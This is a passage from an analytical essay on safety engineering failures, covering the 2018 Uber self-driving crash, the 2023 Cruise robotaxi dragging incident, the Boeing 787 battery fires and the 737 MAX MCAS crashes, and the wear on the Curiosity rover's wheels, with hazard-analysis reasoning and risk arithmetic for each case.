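
There is a strong case that Uber could have foreseen the crash and failed as an organisation to prevent it. Its training course used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, although the NTSB report elsewhere uses the word "occasionally". At the site, a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath, and there were signs against crossing. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement, noting that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections.

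Nolte and colleagues illustrate hazard analysis with the example of a pedestrian about to step out between parked cars. They wrote seven years after the crash, so their example is weak evidence of what engineers considered routine in 2018. Uber's training course is much better evidence.

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. The people who trained the operators knew about jaywalkers, but apparently nobody was responsible for checking that the software could handle them.

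A defender of Uber's engineers could argue that any list of hazards made in advance will have gaps. A German paper on STPA for automated driving, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), warns that if analysts forget a hazardous behaviour at the start, they will not document the unsafe commands that could cause it. Incident records would not have filled this gap. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but had not hit a pedestrian in any of them, and the city's ten-year crash record for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian injuries. The NTSB also accepts that a system under development will contain errors. According to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, NTSB investigator Ensar Becic later said that the challenge of vehicle automation "has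 not been solved" and that road testing still carried inherent risk.

This defence is more convincing for the way the software failed than for the hazard. A person crossing a road is a familiar hazard, unlike the unknown planet that Gansch and Adee use to illustrate ontological uncertainty. It would have been harder to foresee that changing the pedestrian's label would erase the evidence of her movement. Still, an analyst who applied "intermittent", one of the four guide words in the depot analysis, to object labelling would have had to ask what happens when the label keeps changing.

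It is also unclear whether jaywalkers were missing from Uber's list of hazards. The NTSB faults the company's risk assessment but does not describe a written hazard list for the software. Uber trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, so it may have recognised the hazard and relied on the operator to handle it. In that case, its mistake was to trust a single safeguard that it had reason to think was weak.

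The defence is right that no list will contain every combination of conditions that can confuse the software. But both City Safety and an attentive operator could brake without knowing why Uber's software had failed. The NTSB similarly concludes that the risk from a developing system's limitations depends on the other layers of protection around it, and that Uber had not managed the limitations it should have anticipated.

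### What the investigators concluded and recommended

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It also found three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight. The software's failure to predict Herzberg's path appears among the findings but not in the statement of probable cause. Prosecutors had said earlier in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family out of court, according to *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for AI-based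 systems.

The NTSB made six recommendations, none of which concerned how software should predict a pedestrian's path. It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, which covers safety policy, the control of risks, and continuing checks on whether the controls work. It asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and asked the agency to evaluate them. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had submitted an assessment, although 62 held permits to test in California. UL 4600, a safety standard then awaiting approval, focused on finished vehicles and would not have filled the gap for road tests.

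The NTSB also asked Arizona to require each developer to submit an application with a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. Pennsylvania had already issued guidance strongly influenced by the crash. For tests above 25 mph, the guidance called for either a second person in the front of the car or extra training for a single operator. Arizona had suspended Uber's testing but had not changed its rules by the time the NTSB reported, 20 months after the crash, so other developers could still test there the way Uber had.

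## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The car, which had no one inside, stopped and then injured her further by carrying out a manoeuvre that Cruise had designed to reduce danger after a collision. She survived with severe injuries. In the Uber crash five years earlier, the car hit a pedestrian because its software braked too late.

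Most of the public evidence comes from investigations that Cruise paid for. Cruise (2024) filed the results with the California Public Utilities Commission as a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and a heavily redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two accounts into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). He advises readers to assume that both accounts present Cruise as favourably as possible.

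### Two collisions in three seconds

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. After the light turned green, the woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the robotaxi's lane, while the robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. She did clear the lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan's driver hit her at 21.7 mph without braking. The car carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her in front of the robotaxi, and the driver fled.

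The robotaxi's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and almost two seconds before they collided, it was predicting paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route, not with each other. The woman landed 21.5 feet ahead of the robotaxi's bumper, 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The software ordered braking about half a second after she landed, and the robotaxi was travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her.

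Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she landed, 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. Exponent also argues that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, because such a driver needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, but only 2.9 seconds separated the two collisions. Adding these times is too pessimistic, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. Based on the recorded speeds, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from the point of impact when the Nissan hit the woman. A driver who reacted in two seconds could have stopped in about 20 metres, but one who took three seconds could not have stopped in time.

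A more cautious approach would also have left more time. Both vehicles accelerated, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, apparently whatever the traffic lights show (Koopman, 2024, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*).

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software decided whether the car should pull over or stay where it was. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA as recall 23E-086, the decision depended on what the car had hit, which side of the car had taken the impact, and how severe the collision seemed. A frontal collision with a person called for an emergency stop. The software treated a side collision as less severe and responded with an "outermost lane stop", in which the car drove to the edge of the road before parking.

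The manoeuvre was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the definition does not require the remaining risk to be the lowest possible.

The software detected the collision with the woman but calculated her position incorrectly. It located impacts using the positions of tracked objects just before contact. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its laser scanners could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

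Even then the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and set off again 0.05 seconds later with her underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

The car stopped, with a rear wheel on the pedestrian's legs, because her body was holding it back. One wheel spun at a different speed from the others, and the software registered a degraded state, a category Cruise had defined for vehicle malfunctions. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to pull over.

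In a fault tree, the misjudged impact and the map error would be inputs to an AND gate, since the car would have stayed still if either had been absent. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash, and evidently did not count the map error as one. It also found that the software's failure to keep recognising the woman as a pedestrian did not affect what the car did after hitting her. Cruise had programmed the collision response to treat everything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The car still drove off because Cruise's design allowed it to do so after a side impact, even one with a possible person.

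### How a countermeasure becomes a hazard

Pulling over is the right response to most minor collisions. A car that stays in a traffic lane can be hit from behind, and it blocks other vehicles, including ambulances. San Francisco had complained for months about robotaxis that stopped and blocked its streets. Koopman suggests that this pressure may explain why Cruise's cars pulled over so quickly, although the only reason given in the redacted reports is to reach a minimal risk condition.

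Such a manoeuvre can look good on average, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that after 1,000 side collisions, every car stays in its lane until a recovery crew arrives ten minutes later, and 10 of the cars are hit by another vehicle. Pulling over at once would prevent all 10 crashes, but in one of the 1,000 cases there is a person under the car. If each crash would injure one person just as seriously, pulling over harms one person instead of ten. An analyst who compared only these two options would approve pulling over.

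Waiting briefly for a human to look would be better than either. If the 10 crashes are spread evenly over the ten minutes, a 30-second wait would lead to half a crash per 1,000 collisions, and a remote operator who sees the trapped person can keep the car still. Cruise's remote operators in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

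An analysis can easily miss this kind of harm if it considers hazards one at a time. According to Koopman and Widen, the car industry usually identifies each hazard, analyses its risk, and reduces that risk until no single hazard is unreasonably dangerous. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require examining how the risks from unrelated hazards affect each other, or adding them up. A worksheet would list "pull over" next to "stopped in a traffic lane after a collision", and "brake and stay put" next to "collision with a pedestrian". Both entries are correct, but the car injured the woman further by applying the first countermeasure to the second hazard, a combination that neither row covers.

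The arithmetic of a bow-tie diagram has the same weakness. Each barrier multiplies the accident rate by a probability, so adding a barrier can never raise the calculated rate. To include the harm from pulling over, an analyst has to enter the manoeuvre a second time, as a threat.

STPA is better suited to finding the problem, because its analysts ask whether giving each command could cause a hazard. For the command "pull over", a fairly obvious case is when a person is under the car. But Koopman notes that outsiders do not know whether Cruise overlooked the risk or recorded and accepted it, because neither investigation covered the company's safety engineering.

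Other countermeasures, such as Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking, have had similar side effects. Cruise issued another recall in August 2024, covering 1,194 vehicles. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) explains that the cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, which increased the risk of a crash.

### Once every 10 to 100 million miles

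The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

Cruise then spent about three weeks investigating how rare such a collision was. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. This estimate covers only collisions involving the defect in the collision detection software.

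The fleet had driven just over five million miles when the crash happened, according to a Cruise figure that Quinn Emanuel cites. If such a collision happens once every 10 million miles, the pessimistic end of Cruise's range, the expected number in five million miles is 0.5. The probability of at least one is then 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, so the crash would be unsurprising. At the optimistic end, once every 100 million miles, the expected number is 0.05 and the probability is about 5%, so the crash would have been bad luck. The fleet's observed rate, one such crash in five million miles, is higher than both, but a single event is very weak evidence of the true rate.

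Cruise could fairly object that this comparison is biased, because nobody would have calculated a rate for this defect if the crash had not happened. The same reasoning also makes the label "edge case" less reassuring. If a fleet's cars have 20 unrelated defects that each cause a serious collision once every 100 million miles, the fleet will have a serious collision every five million miles, and each one would be an edge case. Koopman similarly argues that relatively rare events account for most of the danger on public roads, where fatalities are commonly counted per 100 million miles.

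Cruise based its estimate on historical driving data and extensive simulation, but did not publish the calculation. It could presumably use the driving data to estimate how often a car hits, or nearly hits, a person who is low on the ground, and simulation to estimate how often the software would then mistake the impact for a side collision and drive on. The second part is easier to estimate because Cruise could run its actual software through thousands of variations. It had very few real collisions from which to estimate the first.

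The result also depends on which situations Cruise counted as comparable. People thrown into the lane by another car are very rare, but a cyclist may fall in front of a robotaxi, or a pedestrian may trip. The recall describes the defect broadly enough to include them, as one that could follow a collision with any pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Neither driving data nor simulation can account for a situation that has not yet occurred and that nobody has thought to simulate. Cruise does not explain what the tenfold range represents, so it would be a mistake to read it as a statistical confidence interval. (Waymo's much higher mileage allows firmer bounds on rare events.)

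A rate per mile also does not show how soon the next collision might come. If each of the 950 recalled vehicles drove 20,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 19 million miles a year. Cruise's estimate would then imply one serious collision from this defect about every six months at the pessimistic end and about every five years at the optimistic end. Cruise was planning to expand to other cities, which would have shortened both intervals.

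### A rare chain of events and a simple rule

In internal statements that Koopman quotes, Cruise employees called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". One argued that nobody could reasonably expect another car to speed up, hit a pedestrian and send her over its roof into the robotaxi's lane. In the recall document, Cruise estimated how often such a crash might recur and then immediately called it a "singular incident".

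The full sequence was improbable. A pedestrian had to stop in the road, a driver had to hit her without braking, her body had to land in the next lane with one leg raised, and the map had to be wrong at that spot. No team would have written down that exact combination in advance. But Koopman argues that it is quite foreseeable for a car to hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane.

Koopman and Widen have a stronger answer, which does not depend on foreseeing the Nissan. They object to moving a vehicle that has just struck someone before establishing where the injured person is. A rule against this would protect a person under the car however they got there. The engineers would need to list only one hazard, a person under a car that is about to move.

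The software was already treating the object as a person, and a remote operator could have checked within seconds. This weakens a possible defence of Cruise, that the rule works only if the software knows it has hit a person and that a car which refuses to move after touching a traffic cone will block the street. Other signs were that the anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over the woman, and that her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Even Exponent, which is lenient about the first impact, concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed a collision and would not have driven on without investigating.

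Koopman also thinks a safety driver in the car would probably have prevented the dragging. The Tempe operator's failure to notice a hazard is a reason for some caution, but that hazard was silent, whereas even a distracted driver would have felt the car run over something.

### The recall and the end of the service

Cruise changed the collision detection software and said that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. The recall documents do not mention correcting the map, predicting collisions between other road users, or requiring the car to locate people before it moves. The update may therefore have fixed this mistake without adopting that more general rule.

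California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledged that part of the stated reason was its failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video for officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, without pointing out what happened after the first stop. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. A regulator that relied on those reports would have had no sign that the pull-over manoeuvre was dangerous.

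Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Vogt had resigned and that the company had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Cruise resumed driving with human supervisors in May 2024, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

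## Boeing's 787 and 737 MAX: failure rates and pilot reactions assumed at certification

Cruise estimated how often its rare collision would recur only after one had happened, but aircraft manufacturers have to make such estimates in advance. Under the requirements for Boeing's 787, a catastrophic failure, which normally destroys the aircraft and kills many people, must have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour. For a hazardous failure, which may seriously injure or kill a few people, the limit is one in 10 million. The manufacturer assigns each failure to a severity class and shows by analysis and tests that the design meets the limit for that class. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reviews the result. Boeing followed this process for the batteries of the 787 and for an automatic trim function on the 737 MAX. Within two years of certification,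 both aircraft had failures that Boeing had rated as much rarer or much less serious than they proved to be.

### Two battery failures in 52,000 flight hours

The 787 has two lithium-ion batteries of the same model. One is the main battery, and the other is for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground. On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, and a mechanic found two flames at the front of the auxiliary battery's case. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan after its main battery failed. In both incidents, battery cells vented, meaning that internal pressure forced out gas or electrolyte.

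Boeing had required the probability of smoke from a battery to be less than one in 10 million per flight hour, and it estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million hours. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the whole 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours by the time of the two incidents. If Boeing's estimate was right, the expected number of events in that time was 52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052. Assuming that events occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of two or more is

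1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135,

or about 1 in 74,000. If the estimate applied to each of the two batteries separately, the probability rises to about 1 in 19,000, which is hardly better.

Boeing's estimate was far more likely to be wrong than to look bad by chance, even though an airliner's safety assessment contains many estimates. If Boeing had made 1,000 such estimates and all were correct, the probability that any of them would look this bad would be about 1 in 74. Two events in 52,000 hours suggest a rate of one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times what Boeing expected. Two events are too few to determine the rate precisely, but even the bottom of a 95% confidence interval is more than 40 times the estimate. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three cases of overheating cells in less than 250,000 flight hours, a rate at least 120 times the estimate.

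### Where the one in 10 million came from

Boeing based the figure on data from GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries. GS Yuasa had no service record for the 787's cells, so it estimated a failure rate from its record with about 14,000 large industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed.

A sample with no failures can support a very low failure rate. By a common rule, if nothing has failed in T hours, the true rate is below 3/T with 95% confidence. Each 787 battery has eight cells, so one venting per 10 million battery hours means one per 80 million cell-hours. Under the rule, supporting that rate takes 240 million cell-hours without a failure. If the industrial cells ran continuously, 14,000 of them would reach that total in about two years, so the sample may well have been large enough.

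The weakness was in applying the result to an aircraft. A failure rate measured in one kind of service holds in another only if the conditions match, which is also a concern with Waymo's crash statistics. The NTSB found no documented comparison between the loads and environment of the industrial cells and those of the 787. Aircraft cells, for example, go through altitude changes that industrial cells do not. Laboratory tests after the incidents found that the heavy current needed to start the auxiliary power unit could overheat a riveted joint inside a cell, but only after several normal starts. Data from more industrial cells would have made the estimate seem more reliable without revealing these problems.

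Boeing also assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would make that cell release smoke without affecting its neighbours or starting a fire. It therefore identified overcharging as the only known cause of a battery fire, and set out to make overcharging rarer than once in a billion hours. The assumption about short circuits made each event look much milder than it was, though it did not affect the estimated rate, because one venting cell already counted as an event. In Boston, a short circuit in one cell set off the other seven and led to the fire.

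The main evidence for the assumption was a single 2006 test in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery. The cell smoked, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. American and Japanese investigators repeated the test after the incidents and got different results.

| Nail test | Battery case | Temperature | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
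| Before certification (2006) | Not grounded | About 10 to 15°C | No |
| After the incidents | Not grounded | 70°C | Yes, to all cells |
| After the incidents | Grounded | 70°C | Yes |
| After the incidents | Grounded | 30°C | Yes |
| After the incidents | Not grounded | 30°C | No |

In the aircraft, the battery case is grounded, meaning electrically connected to the airframe. GS Yuasa's original test used a cool, ungrounded preproduction battery, and the one later test in which the failure did not spread also used an ungrounded battery at a moderate temperature. Five tests are too few to prove a pattern, but repeating the original test in other conditions would probably have exposed the problem. The battery's maximum operating temperature, the 70°C in the table, was also too high. Boeing had used the same limit as for the nickel-cadmium batteries in its other aircraft, but the lithium-ion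 cells start to heat themselves at 62°C.

Boeing's written safety assessment never stated the assumption that a failure would stay in one battery cell. Boeing representatives and FAA engineers reviewed the assessment several times without noticing the omission. The FAA had set a special condition that the battery design must prevent uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure, but nobody had traced that condition to a test in which a cell overheats.

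The FAA announced a review of the 787's critical systems four days after the Boston fire, and grounded the US fleet after the second incident. Boeing then redesigned the battery to stop a failure from spreading. It also put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure limits the damage even if cells fail more often than expected, so its protection depends much less on estimating the failure rate correctly.

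### MCAS and its single sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor. Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing countered the nose-up tendency partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

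MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but a false reading from one was enough to activate the system. In the preliminary summary of its review, the FAA (2021) lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

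On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed from the right one by 59 degrees, and that aircraft also crashed, killing 157 people.

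*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), an NTSB report with recommendations to the FAA, explains that Boeing's safety assessment included MCAS activating unintentionally and moving the stabiliser as far as it could. Boeing classed this hazard as "major", above "minor" but below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure may reduce control or redundancy, or increase the crew's workload, and its probability should be remote.

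The hazard class also affected how much scrutiny the sensor received. FMEA is used in aircraft certification partly to show that no known single failure has catastrophic effects. If Boeing had classed unintended activation as catastrophic, it would have had a hard time justifying a design in which one faulty sensor could cause that activation.

### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

Boeing chose the lower class because it expected the pilots to correct the problem. It assumed that they would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could override it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to remove the extra force on the control column and would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing made them for all its models.

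The passage of the guidance that Boeing relied on calls for "immediate action" but doesn't give a number of seconds. The flight recorder from the Ethiopian aircraft shows that MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain began to counter the movement with the trim switches about three seconds after it stopped, or roughly 12 seconds after it began, and reversed only part of it.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose drop. On the accident flights, the false angle-of-attack reading that activated MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Boeing's test included none of these warnings because, the company explained, it wanted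 to examine the pilots' response whatever the cause of the activation. That is a reasonable way to cover many causes with one test, but it left out the distractions that the pilots on the accident flights faced.

In a bow-tie diagram, the crew would be the barrier between an MCAS activation and a crash. Like the van's emergency brake in fog, this barrier was not independent of the trigger, because the sensor that activated MCAS also confused the crew.

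Three crews are known to have faced the failure. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew switched off the electric trim after several MCAS activations, switched it back on, then switched it off for good when the problem returned, and landed safely. The crew of flight 610 countered the nose-down movements but did not fully reverse the last few. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. The recorded data suggest that they later switched it back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, and investigators knew of them only because two aircraft had crashed. But one success in three is hard to reconcile with an analysis that relied on pilots responding correctly.

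### How the function outgrew its assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight, high-speed turns and later changed it to also work at low speeds. The FAA commissioned an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. In a letter introducing JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's chair, Christopher Hart, writes that MCAS evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". A more aggressive system gives a crew less time before the aircraft becomes difficult to control, so the change made the assumption that pilots would react immediately more important.

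The JATR found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments to reflect the changes to MCAS, and had not adequately reviewed the assumptions behind them. According to the NTSB, after Boeing decided in March 2016 to revise MCAS for low speeds, it had pilots try the new version in a motion simulator and concluded that the severity class should stay the same. These accounts are compatible because that check relied on Boeing's earlier assumptions about how pilots would react.

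The certification rules made the problem harder to see. The 737 MAX was a modified version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing mainly had to show that the changed parts, and any parts the changes affected, met the requirements. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the review because they were the same as on the previous model and MCAS did not affect them, even though MCAS had given them a new and dangerous role. The JATR recommended that such reviews also cover parts that can affect a change. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules when they treated the aircraft as a modified 737, so stricter compliance would not have closed this gap.

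The panel also criticises the FAA, which had delegated a high proportion of the approvals to Boeing and knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual for crews, which left the FAA board that assesses training needs without a full picture of the system. The pilots, who were the main barrier against unintended activation of MCAS, had a manual that did not describe it.

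### The forecast of 15 more accidents

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA calculated that if Boeing did nothing, an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). A committee of the US House of Representatives made the calculation public a year later, FlightGlobal reported.

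The FAA used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes in detail. The basic formula is

fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × probability that an occurrence ends in an accident × severity.

For MCAS, an occurrence would be a false sensor reading that activates the system. Analysts estimate the number of occurrences from the failure rate, the size of the fleet and the hours it will fly. The second factor includes the chance that the pilots fail to recover. Severity is the share of people on board who would die, which is close to 1 in a crash like Lion Air's.

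For passenger fleets, the FAA's guideline calls for corrective action if the total risk over the fleet's remaining life exceeds 0.02. The result for the 737 MAX was about 770 times that threshold. An FAA representative said in the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’* that an unsafe condition had been obvious from the start and that the calculation only provided additional context.

The FAA decides separately whether the aircraft may keep flying until the fix is ready. TARAM gives no threshold for grounding a fleet, a step only the head of the FAA can order. Under TARAM, though, an aircraft should not carry passengers if the risk to each person on board exceeds one death per 100,000 flight hours. The MAX was probably far below this limit, even though the same flaw could look intolerable over the fleet's lifetime. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years,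 the fleet flies 360 million hours in total. Over that time, 15.4 accidents that kill everyone on board imply a risk of one in 23 million per hour, more than 200 times below the limit.

The decision is harder to reconcile with another guideline, which says that the expected number of deaths should not exceed three while operators are waiting for a fix. The forecast amounts to about one crash every three years, with some 170 deaths in each, so the expected number would reach three in less than three weeks. Reaching three would have taken longer with the fleet of late 2018, which was much smaller than 4,800, but the case for letting the aircraft keep flying still depended on how much the FAA could reduce the risk in the meantime.

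The FAA intended to reduce the risk by instructing pilots. On 7 November 2018, before it had completed the calculation, it issued an emergency directive that described the signs of the failure and told crews to switch off the electric trim and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The Washington Examiner reported that the agency believed this would give Boeing time to develop new software. The FAA was still relying on pilots' reactions, the safeguard that had just failed, but with better instructions.

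Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft as soon as it had the result. He said that similar calculations for other aircraft had predicted 10 fatal accidents or fewer. The FAA representative replied that such studies often overstate the danger. The second crash came 132 days after the first. At the forecast's average rate, the chance of another crash in that time was about 12%, and lower still for a small fleet whose crews had received a warning. The second crash is therefore weak evidence that the forecast was too low rather than too high.

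According to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, the FAA finished a new calculation on 12 March 2019, two days after the Ethiopian crash. It grounded the aircraft the next day. The National Academies later criticised TARAM for producing single figures without a range of uncertainty, which makes it hard for decision-makers to know how much to trust the figures. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 calculation with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

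### The case for numerical targets

Manufacturers cannot confirm a failure probability of one in a billion per hour before an aircraft enters service. By the 3/T rule, doing so would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 200 years of flying by 4,800 aircraft at 3,000 hours a year each. This does not necessarily mean they should stop putting numbers on rare failures.

But service experience can refute a low estimate much faster than it can confirm one. The battery estimate was wrong from the day Boeing adopted it. It implied only about a 1 in 190 chance of even one event in 52,000 hours, so the Boston fire alone gave good reason to doubt it. If Boeing had written only that venting was "very unlikely", it could have called the first fire, and perhaps the second, bad luck. But Boeing's assessment did not state the assumption that a failed cell would not affect its neighbours,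 so reviewers could not challenge it.

Counting flight hours would have been a poor way to find the problem with MCAS, because the first clear evidence was a crash. The later changes to MCAS were a reason to reopen the hazard analysis, including the parts about unchanged equipment, whether or not "major" was the right class for the original design. Manufacturers can require such a review whenever engineers give a function more power or let it operate in a wider range of conditions, without waiting for data from service.

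Boeing had written down its assumptions about how pilots would react, so the NTSB could compare them with what the crews did. But nobody had tested the assumptions with all the alerts that a faulty sensor would produce. The assumptions also included no probability of crew failure, comparable to the battery's one in 10 million, that a test could have contradicted. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for this with outside experts, and that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly.

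Under the draft FAA guidance that Boeing used for the 787, a manufacturer that cannot fully justify a critical assumption should build extra caution into the analysis or the design. Boeing did this for the battery after the two failures, when it added the steel enclosure.

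## Curiosity and Ingenuity on Mars: wear and terrain outside the design assumptions

Nobody can replace a part on Mars, whereas Boeing could put the 787's battery in a steel enclosure after it failed. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has operated two machines there that outlived their planned missions and met terrain their designers had not allowed for. The Curiosity rover, which landed in August 2012, had holes in its wheels within 15 months but kept driving for years. The Ingenuity helicopter, which JPL had planned to fly at most five times, flew 72 times and then broke all four rotor blades in one landing.

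### A wheel built for the landing

Curiosity has a mass of 899 kg and six aluminium wheels, each 50 cm in diameter and 40 cm wide. Nineteen raised treads, called grousers, run across each wheel. The skin between them keeps the rover from sinking into sand and is 0.75 mm thick, the thinnest that JPL could machine. Inside each wheel, a stiffening ring two-thirds of the way across connects the wheel to six titanium springs that serve as spokes.

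Curiosity's wheels were also its landing gear. Haggart and Waydo (2008), in *The Mobility System Wheel Design for NASA's Mars Science Laboratory Mission*, explain that driving determined the wheel's size and shape, while landing determined its structure. A thicker skin would have added a lot of mass. Since each wheel had to land only once, the designers accepted that the skin might dent or even tear on landing, provided the wheel could still turn and climb afterwards.

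JPL put a prototype rover through more than 50 simulated landings. The landings tore the wheels' skin in many places, but the rover then drove as well as before. To test wear from driving, engineers ran a single wheel over imitation Martian soil and rock for more than the tens of kilometres it was required to last. They were mainly comparing surface coatings, and chose a hard anodised one.

NASA's *Premature Wear of the MSL Wheels*, a review of lessons from the mission, criticises these life tests. The tests ran a wheel alone, with no other wheels pushing it. The artificial ground was too smooth, and the tests did not allow for rocks that cannot move. The engineers had concentrated on the landing because they expected it to be the worst moment for the wheels, but it caused only one minor crack.

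### How the wheels tore

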